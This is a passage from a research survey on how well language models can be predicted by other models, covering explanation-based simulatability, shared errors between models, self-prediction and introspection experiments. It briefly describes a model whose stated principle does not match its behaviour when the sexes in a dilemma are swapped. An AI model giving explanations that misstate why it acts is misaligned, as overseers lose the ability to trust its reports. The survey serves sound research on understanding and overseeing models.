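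Much of this help may have come from discouraging false predictions of change. Explanations cut Qwen3-32B's false-change rate from 38.8% to 20.4%. If at least 65% of verdicts stayed the same, that drop accounts for its entire 11.9-point gain, and the explanations did not help it foresee actual changes. The "no change" rule would then have produced the same benefit without any explanations.

On other questions the bias is reversed. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, used yes/no questions such as whether Aristotle used a laptop, followed by an altered version of each. Their predictors tended to predict that the target would give the same answer to the altered version. When GPT-4's first answer was wrong, seeing its explanation made them 20 to 30 percentage points less likely to predict the same answer on follow-ups written by language models.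 Explanations raised the weaker predictor's accuracy by about 30 points on average and the stronger one's by about 15. The predictors could decline to answer, and some of this rise probably came from their declining less often. On one set of questions, the weaker predictor scored 40.5% without explanations, worse than chance.

The explanations helped people much less. In the same study, 28 volunteers predicted GPT-4's answers with 61.4% accuracy before reading its explanations and 63.4% after. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, far more than their accuracy justified.

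Some explanations mislead predictors. Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors forecast wrongly after reading it. This happened in 15.1% of cases for Qwen 3 0.6B and 5.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. These figures include cases where the predictors would have been wrong anyway, so they overstate the harm done by the explanations. In one clear example, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It let the car continue and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the sexes were swapped, it chose to swerve.

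Larger models did not always give more useful explanations. The normalized gain rose steadily with size in the Qwen 3 family and somewhat less steadily in Gemma 3, but showed no clear trend among the proprietary models. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, which covers 75 models from 13 families, found a positive trend with size using other measures.

### Explanations written by other models

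An explanation may help a predictor by revealing how the particular target model decides, or by offering sensible reasoning about the task that would help predict any model. To separate these effects, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same verdict.

The targets' own explanations were more useful than another model's in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points of normalized gain. In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both judged that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2 stressed her short time at the company, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 stressed her low pay for someone of her age and education. A second employee had been there longer and had a higher degree. GPT-5.2 judged that she would stay, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 that she would leave. All five predictors got both of these verdicts right when they read the target's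 own explanation and wrong when they read the other model's.

Such cases bear on whether a model has privileged access to itself, but they account for little of the total benefit. Explanations from other models produced between 88% and 95% of the normalized gain, so most of what the predictors learned was not specific to the target model.

In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) found a larger difference with free-text answers. They asked GPT-5-mini to predict how three smaller models would answer questions about a passage. Reading Llama-3-8B's step-by-step reasoning raised exact matches by 24.0 points when Llama was the target and by an average of 18.2 points for the other two models, so about three-quarters of the benefit carried over. The 24-point gain may be too high, because in one of their examples the reasoning already covers the second question, and the predictor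 could have copied the answer from it.

### Predicting decisions from a model's beliefs

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested steadiness more directly by asking each model about the same case in 16 ways. They used nine models and 500 cases in each of three settings: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the hidden werewolf in a party game, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. Three of the questions asked how likely something was, such as whether the patient had the disease. The other 13 asked for a decision, such as whether to screen the patient or accept a bet that the patient was ill.

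Their predictor is a statistical formula. It assumes that the model's answers about a case all depend on one hidden number *z* between 0 and 1, which Smolin and Wilder interpret as the model's degree of belief. The chance *p* that the model says yes to a given decision is

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α + β log(*z* / (1 − *z*)).

For each decision, α and β together determine the threshold, which is the belief at which the model is equally likely to answer yes or no, and β determines how sharply the model's behaviour changes around that point. Suppose two models both have a threshold of 20% and both assign a 30% probability to a patient being ill. With β = 1, the model recommends screening 63% of the time, and with β = 5, 94% of the time. An observer who knows the belief and the threshold will forecast "screen" for both models, and will be right much more often about the model with the higher β.

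Smolin and Wilder fitted the formula to each model on part of the cases. On new cases, they inferred the belief from the three likelihood answers and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They also inferred the belief from the decisions and used it to predict the likelihood answers. They scored the predictions with a concordance index, which extends the AUROC to answers with more than two values. The most capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and the less capable ones scored much lower. Overall, predictability rose with the models' scores on a general index of capability.

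Predicting the stronger models also took less information. For the best of them, a single reported probability gave over 90% of the predictive performance of all the other answers combined. Smolin and Wilder also fitted the formula in two of the settings and applied it to the third without refitting. The predictions stayed accurate for the most capable models but became much worse for the others.

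The weaker models were also more sensitive to how a decision was presented. Three presentations call for the same choice: a rule to screen at a probability of one-third or more, a bet that pays two points for every point at risk, and a statement that a missed case costs twice as much as a needless test. Weaker models often accepted the bet only at a higher probability. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of three models that Smolin and Wilder examined closely, behaved almost the same way under all three presentations.

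This is better evidence for steadiness than the forecasts of verdicts, because a formula with a few fitted numbers shares no training with the target and cannot succeed by resembling it. But the formula used the target's own answers about the same case, which gave it a large advantage over an ordinary predictor. The experiment shows that capable models act in line with their stated beliefs, but a weaker language model would still have to forecast what the target would believe about a new patient.

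### Predictors that solve the task themselves

A language model told to forecast another model's answer may just give its own answer. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) found signs of this when four language models predicted the labels that small text classifiers would assign, such as the profession described in a biography or the emotion in a comment.

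In one condition, the predictors saw only the task description and the text, with no examples of the classifier's behaviour, but they still scored above 70% on several datasets. The classifier had got half of the test cases wrong, so a predictor that always gave the correct label would have scored 50%. To reach 70%, a predictor had to match at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes. The predictors must therefore have been prone to many of the same errors.

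Adding examples and explanations changed few predictions. When Poché and colleagues explicitly told the predictors to simulate the classifier, their scores generally fell. Explanations helped most clearly on a set of easily confused emotions, such as anger and annoyance, where the predictors could rely less on their own judgement. The predictors had at most 15 billion parameters and did no reasoning before answering, so stronger models may follow the instruction to simulate better.

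This criticism applies mainly to the scores without explanations in Mayne and colleagues' experiment, which are the ones that seem to show that stronger models are easier to forecast. The other score, the gain from explanations, largely cancels the effect out, because a predictor that solves the task itself can do so with or without an explanation. Capable models may reach similar verdicts because they learned from similar text, in which case a predictor does well on a strong target by giving its own opinion. The results for Qwen 3 0.6B fit this account better than they fit steadiness.

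A further test could separate the two explanations. Researchers would first have each predictor judge the second case itself, then score its forecasts only on cases where its own verdict differed from the target's. If stronger targets were still easier to forecast on those cases, resemblance between predictor and target could not be the reason.

### Harder and longer tasks

Two-option judgements about people are a poor test of what happens when the target is much more skilled than the predictor. On the six datasets with known answers, the 18 targets' average accuracy ranged from 39% to 67%, where guessing would give 50%. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored about ten points higher than the larger Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each judgement involves weighing about ten facts that all the predictors can understand, so a weaker predictor can apply a stronger target's criteria once it has them.

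A hard mathematics problem is different, because the target's steadiness doesn't tell a predictor that cannot solve the problem what the target will write.

Long tasks are also harder to forecast because errors accumulate. A predictor that is right about each decision 90% of the time, with independent errors, will correctly predict a whole sequence of 20 decisions only 12% of the time. Mayne and colleagues consider extending their measure to free text an open problem. Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025) have begun to study it in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*. Anthropic has applied the same idea to behaviours found in ordinary use, testing whether an explanation helps to predict the effect of editing the prompt. It measures each edit over 30 responses, which partly accounts for the target's randomness.

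Long reasoning may also make a target model less consistent between runs. Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about each case five times, then drew five probability estimates from each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the estimates for a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. Answers from one run also predicted decisions in another run less well than decisions in the same run. A model can therefore act consistently on its beliefs within a run and still be hard to forecast before the run begins. Neither model was among the strongest in the study, so the effect may be smaller in more capable ones.

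## The view that similarity matters more than the gap

Two language models may give the same answer because they learned from much of the same text, share an architecture (the basic design of the network) or went through similar training at the same company. On this view, a predictor mainly needs to be similar to its target, so a weaker model that is similar to the target may predict it better than a stronger model that is less similar. The view also implies that a model should predict itself well.

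Suppose a target answers 80% of a set of four-option questions correctly. An unrelated model with 75% accuracy and independent errors gives the same answer as the target about 62% of the time. A smaller model from the target's own family answers 65% of the questions correctly. If its errors were independent, it would match the target about 54% of the time, but if it shared all of the target's errors, it would match 85% of the time. So the smaller model predicts the target better than the unrelated model does if it shares enough of the target's errors.

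Similarity can matter more when the target is wrong more often. It can change agreement by at most twice the target's error rate, which is 40 percentage points for this target but only 2 for a target that is right 99% of the time. Similarity can also matter more when many outputs are acceptable, as in ordinary prose, which is one reason to choose a draft model from the target's own family.

### Why shared errors are more informative

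Agreement on correct answers is weak evidence that two models are alike, since even unrelated models will both name Paris as the capital of France. Shared wrong answers are stronger evidence. If two models both miss a four-option question and choose among the wrong options at random, they will pick the same one a third of the time. If they do so much more often, something must be pushing them towards the same mistakes.

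Models may give the same wrong answer for reasons other than shared training. One wrong option may appeal to anyone who half understands the question, and sometimes the answer key is wrong. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 and Claude models on 46 questions from GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. On one question, the key lists B, but all four models answered D. Models also favour certain option positions, so two models that tend to choose C when unsure will often agree by chance. The study therefore estimated chance agreement from how often each model chose each letter when it was wrong.

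Correlated errors can also be misleading in forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini estimated probabilities for 568 questions, and their errors had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. But every sensible forecaster makes a large error when an unlikely event happens, and two forecasters who answer 50% to every question have perfectly correlated errors even if their reasons differ.

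### Removing the agreement due to accuracy

Goel and colleagues call their full measure of chance-corrected agreement CAPA (Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement). It uses the probability each model gives to every option, which the simple form does not.

The calculation starts with observed agreement, *c*_obs. For each question, it multiplies the two models' probabilities for each option and adds up the products. The sum is the chance that one answer sampled from each model would match, and *c*_obs is the average of these sums over all questions.

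The next step is to work out how often independent models of the same accuracy would match. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the average probability that each model gives to the right option, and suppose that each model spreads the rest evenly over the wrong options. With *k* options per question, the expected agreement is

*c*_exp = *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) / (*k* − 1).

The last step is the same as in the simple form:

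CAPA = (*c*_obs − *c*_exp) / (1 − *c*_exp).

Goel and colleagues give an example with two questions, each with options A and B. On the first question, A is right, and the models give it probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7. On the second, B is right, but the models give A probabilities of 0.8 and 0.6. The chance that the models' answers match is 0.66 on the first question and 0.56 on the second, so *c*_obs, the average, is 0.61. Each model gives the right option an average probability of 0.55, so *c*_exp is 0.55² + 0.45² = 0.505. CAPA is therefore 0.105 / 0.495, or about 0.21. Error consistency, the older measure, gives this pair a perfect score of 1, because both models are right on the first question and wrong on the second.

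CAPA also depends on confidence. Two identical models that answer half of a set of two-option questions correctly have a CAPA of 0.04 if they always give their preferred option a probability of 0.6, and 0.81 if they always give it 0.95. A rise in CAPA may therefore mean that models have become more confident without becoming more alike.

As with the simple form, a wide gap in accuracy keeps CAPA low. Goel and colleagues discuss a pair of models with accuracies of 20% and 80% on two-option questions. The models would agree 32% of the time by chance, and the 60-point gap limits their agreement to 40%, so their CAPA can be at most 0.12, however closely they are related. The 50% agreement that Goel and colleagues suppose for this pair is therefore impossible.

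### Convergence among strong models

Goel and colleagues calculated CAPA for 130 models, using the models' published answers to MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and 23 tasks from Big-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning problems. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and averaged each model's CAPA with other developers' models in its group. On both datasets, the more accurate models were more alike. The trend held in all 14 subjects of MMLU-Pro and in most of the Big-Bench Hard tasks.

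Greater confidence does not seem to explain the trend, because a version of CAPA that counts only the chosen answers rose in much the same way. Question difficulty is another possible explanation, since strong models mostly fail on hard questions, which may have especially tempting wrong options. Goel and colleagues grouped the questions by how many models got them right and found that similarity was nearly the same across groups, but slightly higher on the hardest questions. That difference could still matter for the strongest models, because most of their errors are on those questions.

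The trend was steeper among models trained to follow instructions than among base models, which have only learned to continue text. Architecture seemed to matter less. Falcon3 Mamba 7B lacks the attention mechanism found in most language models. Its base version had a CAPA of 0.06 with the standard Falcon3 7B, but only 0.01 to 0.02 with Llama and Mistral models of similar accuracy. But among the instruction-tuned versions, the standard Falcon3 was more similar to Llama and Mistral (0.16 to 0.17) than to Falcon3 Mamba (0.11).

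None of this shows that a weak model resembles a strong one, because the trend compares only models in the same accuracy group. If strong models become more like one another while a small model stays the same, the small model gets no better at predicting them and may get worse. When discussing models as judges, Goel and colleagues say they expect less accurate models to be less similar to highly capable ones.

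### A weak relative or a strong stranger

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both miss a question, including pairs with unequal accuracy. The study used 349 models' answers to 12,032 questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard and 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions from HELM, a Stanford University leaderboard. On the Hugging Face data, the wrong answers matched 42.3% of the time on average, compared with 12.7% for random wrong answers, which rarely match because most questions have ten options. On HELM, where every question has four options, the average was 60%, compared with 33% for random wrong answers.

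Some pairs of models almost always chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. For example, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 did so on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

In a third dataset, 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions in 1,800 pairings. Kim and colleagues rated 450 pairings by hand and compared how far each model's ratings were from their own. For two models of average quality from different companies, these differences had a correlation of about 0.65.

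Kim and colleagues then used regressions to estimate how much each shared feature adds to agreement on errors with the others held constant. On the Hugging Face data, a shared developer added 6.6 percentage points and a shared architecture 7.6, while a larger difference in size lowered agreement. On HELM, a shared developer added only 2.2 points. In all three datasets, agreement on errors was highest when both models were accurate.

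The regression coefficients also allow a rough comparison of a weak model related to the target with a strong unrelated one. In the table below, a strong model is one standard deviation above the average accuracy and a weak model is one below. A related model shares the target's developer and architecture in the Hugging Face data, but only its developer in the HELM data, where Kim and colleagues had no consistent information on architecture.

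| Predictor for a strong target | Hugging Face: same answer when both are wrong | Hugging Face: same answer overall | HELM: same answer when both are wrong | HELM: same answer overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong stranger | 45% | 55% | 74% | 86% |
| Weak stranger | 38% | 46% | 58% | 66% |
| Weak relative | 52% | 57% | 60% | 67% |

On the Hugging Face data, the weak related model is slightly ahead of the strong unrelated one even over all questions, though a large difference in size would remove most of its lead. On HELM, the strong unrelated model is far ahead. The results may differ partly because of which models count as related. The Hugging Face leaderboard includes many modified versions of other developers' models, so two models with the same architecture may share most of their training. A standard deviation may also represent a larger accuracy gap on HELM. The regressions assume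 that being related adds the same number of points to every pair, so they cannot show whether it helps less as the gap widens.

Goel and colleagues report a case in which a model acting as judge accepted a larger share of answers from a weaker model in its own family than from a stronger model in another family. Qwen2.5-72B marked free-text answers as right or wrong without seeing the correct answers. It accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice versions of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 41% and Llama-3.1-70B scored 51%.

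### Frontier models and small models

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) compared six frontier models (GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 and three Gemini models) with five much smaller open models, each with 9 billion parameters or fewer. Each model chose the better of two responses in 400 pairs from RewardBench, a general test of models as judges, and 300 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, which is about safety. They then calculated the correlation between two models' errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if both models err on exactly the same items.

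| Pair of models | RewardBench | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models from different companies | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Two Gemini models | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Two open models | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| A frontier model and an open model | 0.07 | 0.17 |

Frontier models from different companies were at least as similar to each other as two Gemini models were, but the small models shared few of the frontier models' errors. This is the clearest evidence that strong models can become more similar to each other without becoming more like weak ones.

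A formula in Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, turns these correlations into rates of agreement. If two models have error rates *p* and *q* and an error correlation of ρ, the share of items on which both are wrong is

*pq* + ρ√(*p*(1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*)).

With only two options, models that are both wrong also agree, so their total agreement is 1 − *p* − *q* plus twice this share.

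On RewardBench, the frontier models were right 89% of the time on average and the open models 66%. The formula implies that an open model would match a frontier model's choice about 65% of the time, and another frontier model would match it about 89% of the time. If all errors were independent, the figures would be 62% and 80%. Accuracy therefore accounts for about 18 points of the 24-point difference, and shared errors account for the other 6.

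On PKU-SafeRLHF, frontier and open models were almost equally accurate, at 68% and 65%. An open model would match a frontier model only about 63% of the time, while another frontier model would match it 75% of the time. If errors were independent, those rates would be 55% and 56%, so almost all of the difference comes from shared errors. Similarity therefore mattered more than the capability gap on this dataset, unlike on RewardBench, where the gap mattered more. Many of the "errors" on PKU-SafeRLHF may be judgments that frontier models share but the human labels contradict, and a predictor still has to match those judgments.

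The accuracy gap also limits how high the correlation can be. With the average error rates on RewardBench, the correlation between a frontier model and an open one could not exceed about 0.49. The observed correlation of 0.07 is far below that limit, so the accuracy gap does not fully explain it.

Frontier models resemble each other partly because they find the same items hard. When Hossain and colleagues adjusted for how hard each item was for the other frontier models, the average correlation fell from 0.47 to 0.28 on RewardBench and by more than half, to 0.19, on PKU-SafeRLHF. Adjusting for how hard each item was for the open models made little difference, so what small models find hard was a poor guide to what frontier models find hard. It was a better guide in Ashuach and colleagues' experiments on factual questions, where the models were closer in size.

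### How much family and style matter

Model family had a modest effect on shared errors in Gorbett and colleagues' experiments. They used 15 open models from five families, with 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters, and trained probes on the models' activations to judge whether claims were true. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them. But two models from the same family both accepted a given false claim 9.8% of the time, hardly more than the 8.9% for models from different families. With another type of probe, the rates were 8.4% within families and 8.9% across them. Differences in accuracy had a much larger effect, and the rate for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%.

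Nearly identical models can still make different mistakes. Hossain and colleagues trained two versions of a Qwen judge that differed only in the random seed, and the two versions' errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39. This is slightly lower than the correlation of 0.42 between frontier models from different companies, probably because many of a weak judge's errors are close to guesses, which repeating the training does not reproduce.

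Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tested similarity with the capability gap held constant. They gave 38 models 100 open-ended prompts and ran pairs of responses through a file-compression program. Two responses with similar phrasing and structure take up less space when compressed together. They used this, adjusted for the responses' length and characters, to measure how differently two models write. They then checked how often each of the 703 pairs of models gave the same wrong answers on ten benchmarks. They estimated how often this would happen by chance from the other 36 models' wrong answers to the same questions, to account for wrong options that many models choose.

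Pairs of models with more different writing styles shared fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks, even after adjusting for their average accuracy, their capability gap and how similar their responses were in meaning. The average correlation was −0.22, so style accounted for only about 5% of the remaining variation in shared errors. The correlation was stronger, at −0.45, on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. Similarity therefore matters beyond the capability gap, but these averages cover all pairs and may not hold for a very weak predictor and a very strong target.

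### Programs that predict several models

In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) tested whether a program fitted to one model's behaviour could predict another's. They had four models play 300-round games of rock-paper-scissors against 15 bots with exploitable patterns. For each model, they used AlphaEvolve, a Google system that writes and improves programs, to find a simple program that predicted the model's next move from the previous ones. They then tried each program on the other models' games.

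The programs for Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 were nearly interchangeable. Using one of these programs in place of the best-fitting one did not lower the score on Gemini 2.5 Pro's games, and lowered it by 0.005 on Gemini 2.5 Flash's and 0.017 on GPT-5.1's. Random guessing scores 0.333 and Flash's own program scores 0.491, so even a well-fitted program was often wrong about the next move.

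The program for GPT OSS 120B, an open OpenAI model that won less often, predicted the other three models poorly. It tracks only how often the opponent has played each move. The Gemini programs also track which move the opponent tends to play after each of its previous moves, and the GPT-5.1 program keeps an even more detailed record. GPT-5.1 is also an OpenAI model, but it played more like Google's models than like GPT OSS 120B. In this game, similar ability predicted similar behaviour better than a shared developer did.

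Wang and colleagues refitted each program's numerical settings to the games of the model it had to predict. Only the form of the strategy, such as the kind of pattern it looks for in an opponent's moves, carried over from one model to another. A predictor without a record of the target's past games would have to guess the settings as well.

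## The view that a model is its own best predictor

If models are better at predicting models similar to themselves, a model should be its own best predictor. This section covers a stronger view, that a model has privileged access to itself, so an outside model would be at a disadvantage even after studying thousands of examples of its behaviour. If so, any outside predictor, however capable, can only do so well.

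### Two models trained on the same facts

Binder and colleagues devised the usual test of this view in 2024. They trained two models on the same examples of the first model's behaviour, then asked both to predict what the first would do in new cases. If the first model did better, it must have drawn on something other than the examples. They used GPT-4o, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.1 70B, all far behind today's best models.

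Each question included a prompt and asked about a property of the target's response. For example, a model that would complete "Near the summits of Mount" with "Fuji" should predict that the second character of its response is "u". Other questions asked whether a number would be even, or whether the model would pick the option that made more money. The roughly 30,000 training examples came from six datasets, including Wikipedia sentences and lists of countries. The test questions asked about the same properties but came from six other datasets, including lists of animals.

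The predictors had to answer immediately, without written reasoning. Otherwise a model could have written out its response to the prompt and read off the second character.

Before training, the models did about as well as the baseline of always giving the commonest answer. After training, each model predicted itself much better than the other did:

| Target | Predicted by Llama 3.1 70B | Predicted by GPT-4o |
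|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-4o | 36.6% | 49.4% |

Llama, the weaker model, predicted itself better than GPT-4o did, by 16.7 points, so GPT-4o's greater capability did not make up for being a different model. GPT-4o also predicted itself better than Llama did, by 12.8 points, but that result alone might only mean that GPT-4o was better at this kind of question.

The table also shows that the weaker model predicted the stronger one slightly better than the stronger predicted the weaker. One model may be easier to predict than the other, so this doesn't mean that stronger models are easier to predict in general, but the capability gap was clearly not the main obstacle.

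More examples did not help the outside model much. In a separate analysis, GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at 35.2% after about 10,000 examples. Its accuracy in predicting GPT-4 levelled off at 36.2%, while GPT-4 predicted itself with 49.6% accuracy. GPT-4o was only slightly better at predicting another OpenAI model than at predicting Llama, although models from the same developer don't necessarily give similar answers.

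Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves, with part of the network working out what the response would be and later layers extracting the property being predicted. On this account, self-prediction is a hidden form of prediction by imitation, and the target model has an advantage because no other model imitates it as well.

Llama's probability estimates also fit this account. The training examples recorded only the target model's top answer to each prompt, not how likely its other answers were. Yet when Llama predicted the second letter of the animal it would name, its probabilities were off by 8.7 percentage points on average, compared with 21.3 for an outside model trained on the same examples. Llama's advantage was less clear on questions about ethical choices.

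Binder and colleagues also changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 responses from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without retraining it to predict itself. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, its forecasts matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. A model that forecasts by working out its own answer would make this adjustment automatically.

### Long responses and related tasks

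The models generally failed to beat the baseline when predicting a property of a long response, such as a film review's sentiment, the name of a story's main character or the word count. Self-simulation would explain this, because a model may be able to work out a single word internally but not a whole review.

Llama also had no advantage over GPT-4o in predicting whether Llama would change its answer when a user asked "Are you sure?". Llama's predictions were 74.5% accurate and GPT-4o's were 76.5% accurate, against a baseline of 50%. Backing down is a general tendency, which an outside model can learn from examples.

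The training also did not give the models broader self-knowledge. On a test of how well a model understands itself and its situation, GPT-4o's score for predicting its own tokens rose from 0.26 to 0.41, but its scores on the other tasks did not consistently improve. It also did not clearly improve at coordinating with copies of itself.

### Models that explain their own computations

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, tested whether a model has privileged access to its own internal workings. In their main experiment, they took *features* from the activations of a target model, Llama 3.1 8B. Features are patterns that respond to a particular kind of text, such as the names of cities. They trained several models to describe what each feature responds to, giving each model the feature as a list of numbers fed directly into the network.

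The table shows two scores out of 100. One measures how well the descriptions matched reference descriptions for new features. The other measures how well the descriptions predicted the behaviour of whole activations, which the training had not covered.

| Model giving the description | New features | Whole activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (the target) | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 77.0 | 49.3 |
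| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |

Li and colleagues take these results as evidence of privileged access, because the target did better than the much more capable Llama 3.1 70B. But Llama 3 8B, an earlier version of the target, did about as well as the target. Closely related models therefore share the advantage, as the similarity view predicts. Li and colleagues also found that models gave better descriptions when their activations were more like the target's.

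The larger model struggled partly because of the input format. Its activations contain more numbers than the target's, so it needed a learned conversion between the two. For the scores in the table, Li and colleagues trained this conversion beforehand. Without that step, Llama 3.1 70B scored only 63.9 on new features and 12.6 on whole activations.

In another experiment, closer to ordinary prediction, they added a hint, such as "Hint: A", to MMLU questions and trained models to predict whether Qwen3-8B's answer would change without the hint, and what the new answer would be. After training, Qwen3-8B got the whole prediction right 83.4% of the time, compared with 58.1% for Llama 3.1 8B. Without training, Qwen3-8B was right 8.9% of the time.

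This 25-point lead is larger than any in the 2024 test, but imitation could explain it. Qwen can predict what it would answer without the hint just by answering the question, while Llama has to predict which questions Qwen gets wrong and how. Li and colleagues did not test a model related to Qwen on this task, so it is unclear whether one would have done as well.

### Controlling for similarity

In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025), Song, Mahowald and Hu criticised the 2024 test for not controlling for similarity between models. They studied 21 open models with 1.5 billion to 405 billion parameters, including copies of the same model trained from different random starting points. Such copies are nearly as similar as two models can be.

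They measured each model's preference between two sentences in two ways. One was to ask the model which sentence was better English. The other was to compare the probabilities it assigned to the sentences, which show what it would actually tend to write. For every pair of models A and B, they then calculated the correlation between A's stated preferences and B's probabilities. In simplified form, their analysis fits the equation

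*r*(A, B) = *a* + *b* × similarity(A, B) + *c* × same(A, B).

Here *r*(A, B) is the correlation, similarity(A, B) is how closely the two models' probabilities agree, and same(A, B) is 1 if A and B are the same model and 0 otherwise. If models had privileged access, *c* would be positive, because a model's statements would match its own probabilities better than similarity alone predicts.

Song and colleagues found that *b* was positive but *c* was not. Once they accounted for similarity, a model's statements matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of a copy trained from a different starting point. The statements matched the probabilities of less closely related models slightly better than the model's own, by about 0.05. The pattern was the same when the models chose between two possible next words in Wikipedia articles, news stories, nonsense sentences and random strings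 of words.

However, the grammar experiment was unlikely to reveal a self-advantage. Even within one model, the correlation between stated preferences and probabilities never exceeded 0.25. The models also weren't trained to predict themselves, and Binder and colleagues' models showed little self-knowledge before such training. The results therefore don't refute the 2024 findings, but they show why comparing two unrelated models is not enough.

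### What counts as introspection

In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can tell their own sampling temperature. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two Gemini models wrote sentences at low or high temperatures, then judged which setting had produced their own sentences and each other's. The models judged their own temperature no better than other models did, and no model did better than chance. They nearly always reported a high temperature after a request for a "crazy" sentence and a low one after a request for a factual sentence.

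This is a weak test of privileged access, because the model does not receive the temperature as an input. At most, it could detect that its text contains words to which it would have assigned a low probability.

The more important part of the paper is its definition of introspection. Song and colleagues say that a model introspects only if it learns about its internal states more reliably than an outsider could with the same amount of computation or less. In their example, a patient who learns from a thermometer that he has a fever is not introspecting, because anyone else could have read the thermometer. By this standard, the 2024 result hardly counts as introspection, because anyone who can run Llama can give it the prompt and look at the second character. Song and colleagues nevertheless cite that result as evidence of privileged access.

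Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets different conditions. A model's description of its internal state must be accurate and must depend on that state, so that a different state would have produced a different description. The model must not have inferred the state from its own earlier text, and it must have recognised the state internally before describing it.

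These conditions separate introspection from *self-modelling*, in which a model learns about itself from outside evidence. A model may know from its training that it is a transformer, or notice from its last few sentences that it keeps returning to one subject. This knowledge can help it predict itself, but another model could use the same evidence.

Lindsey tested Claude models for introspection by changing their activations without changing the text they read. For example, he recorded the activations produced by text in capital letters, subtracted those produced by ordinary text, and added the difference to the model's activations in a new conversation. He then asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and correctly identified the injected concept about 20% of the time when he injected it at a suitable layer and strength. In the capital-letters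 example, the model reported the injection before it had written anything from which it could have inferred the concept.

An outsider reading the conversation could not have known about the injection, so this is the most direct evidence that models have some privileged access. But the models usually failed, and the experiment didn't test whether that access helps them predict what they will do.

### Predicting the effect of an edit

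*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), the Anthropic study of behaviours found in ordinary use, tested self-prediction on a much wider range of behaviour. The predictor receives a prompt and the target's response, then predicts whether a particular edit to the prompt would change some aspect of the response.

In one case, Gemma 3 27B was explaining code that contained a function called randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 responses, it said that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9, although the function returns numbers from 2 to 11. When the researchers renamed the parameters "a" and "b", it made this mistake in only one of 30 responses. The names "max" and "min" had apparently misled it.

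To find such cases, Karvonen and colleagues collected 30 responses from each target to each of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations. Claude Opus 4.6 searched the responses for unexpected behaviour and tested possible causes by editing the prompt, usually in 10 to 15 ways. The target wrote another 30 responses after each edit, and a separate model counted how many showed the behaviour.

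Karvonen and colleagues turned these results into claims that a given edit would change the frequency of a behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. They labelled a claim true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and left out edits in between. The false claims are plausible, because Opus 4.6 had chosen each of those edits for testing.

They then removed claims with vague causes, edits that changed several things at once, and results that did not recur when they repeated the edit. This left 1,497 claims about Qwen3-8B and 1,076 about the much larger Qwen3.5-397B. The labels come from running the edits, so they don't depend on whether Opus 4.6 explained the behaviour correctly.

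The outside predictor was Claude Opus 4.8, which read the prompt and response and estimated the probability that each claim was true. Its AUROC on the claims about Gemma 3 27B was 0.814. Karvonen and colleagues also gave it three tools for reading Gemma's activations, but it scored slightly lower with them, between 0.808 and 0.812. One tool describes activations in words, but its descriptions explicitly identified the edited detail as the cause of the behaviour for only 0.6% of the true claims. Gemma's activations may contain more useful information than these tools can extract.

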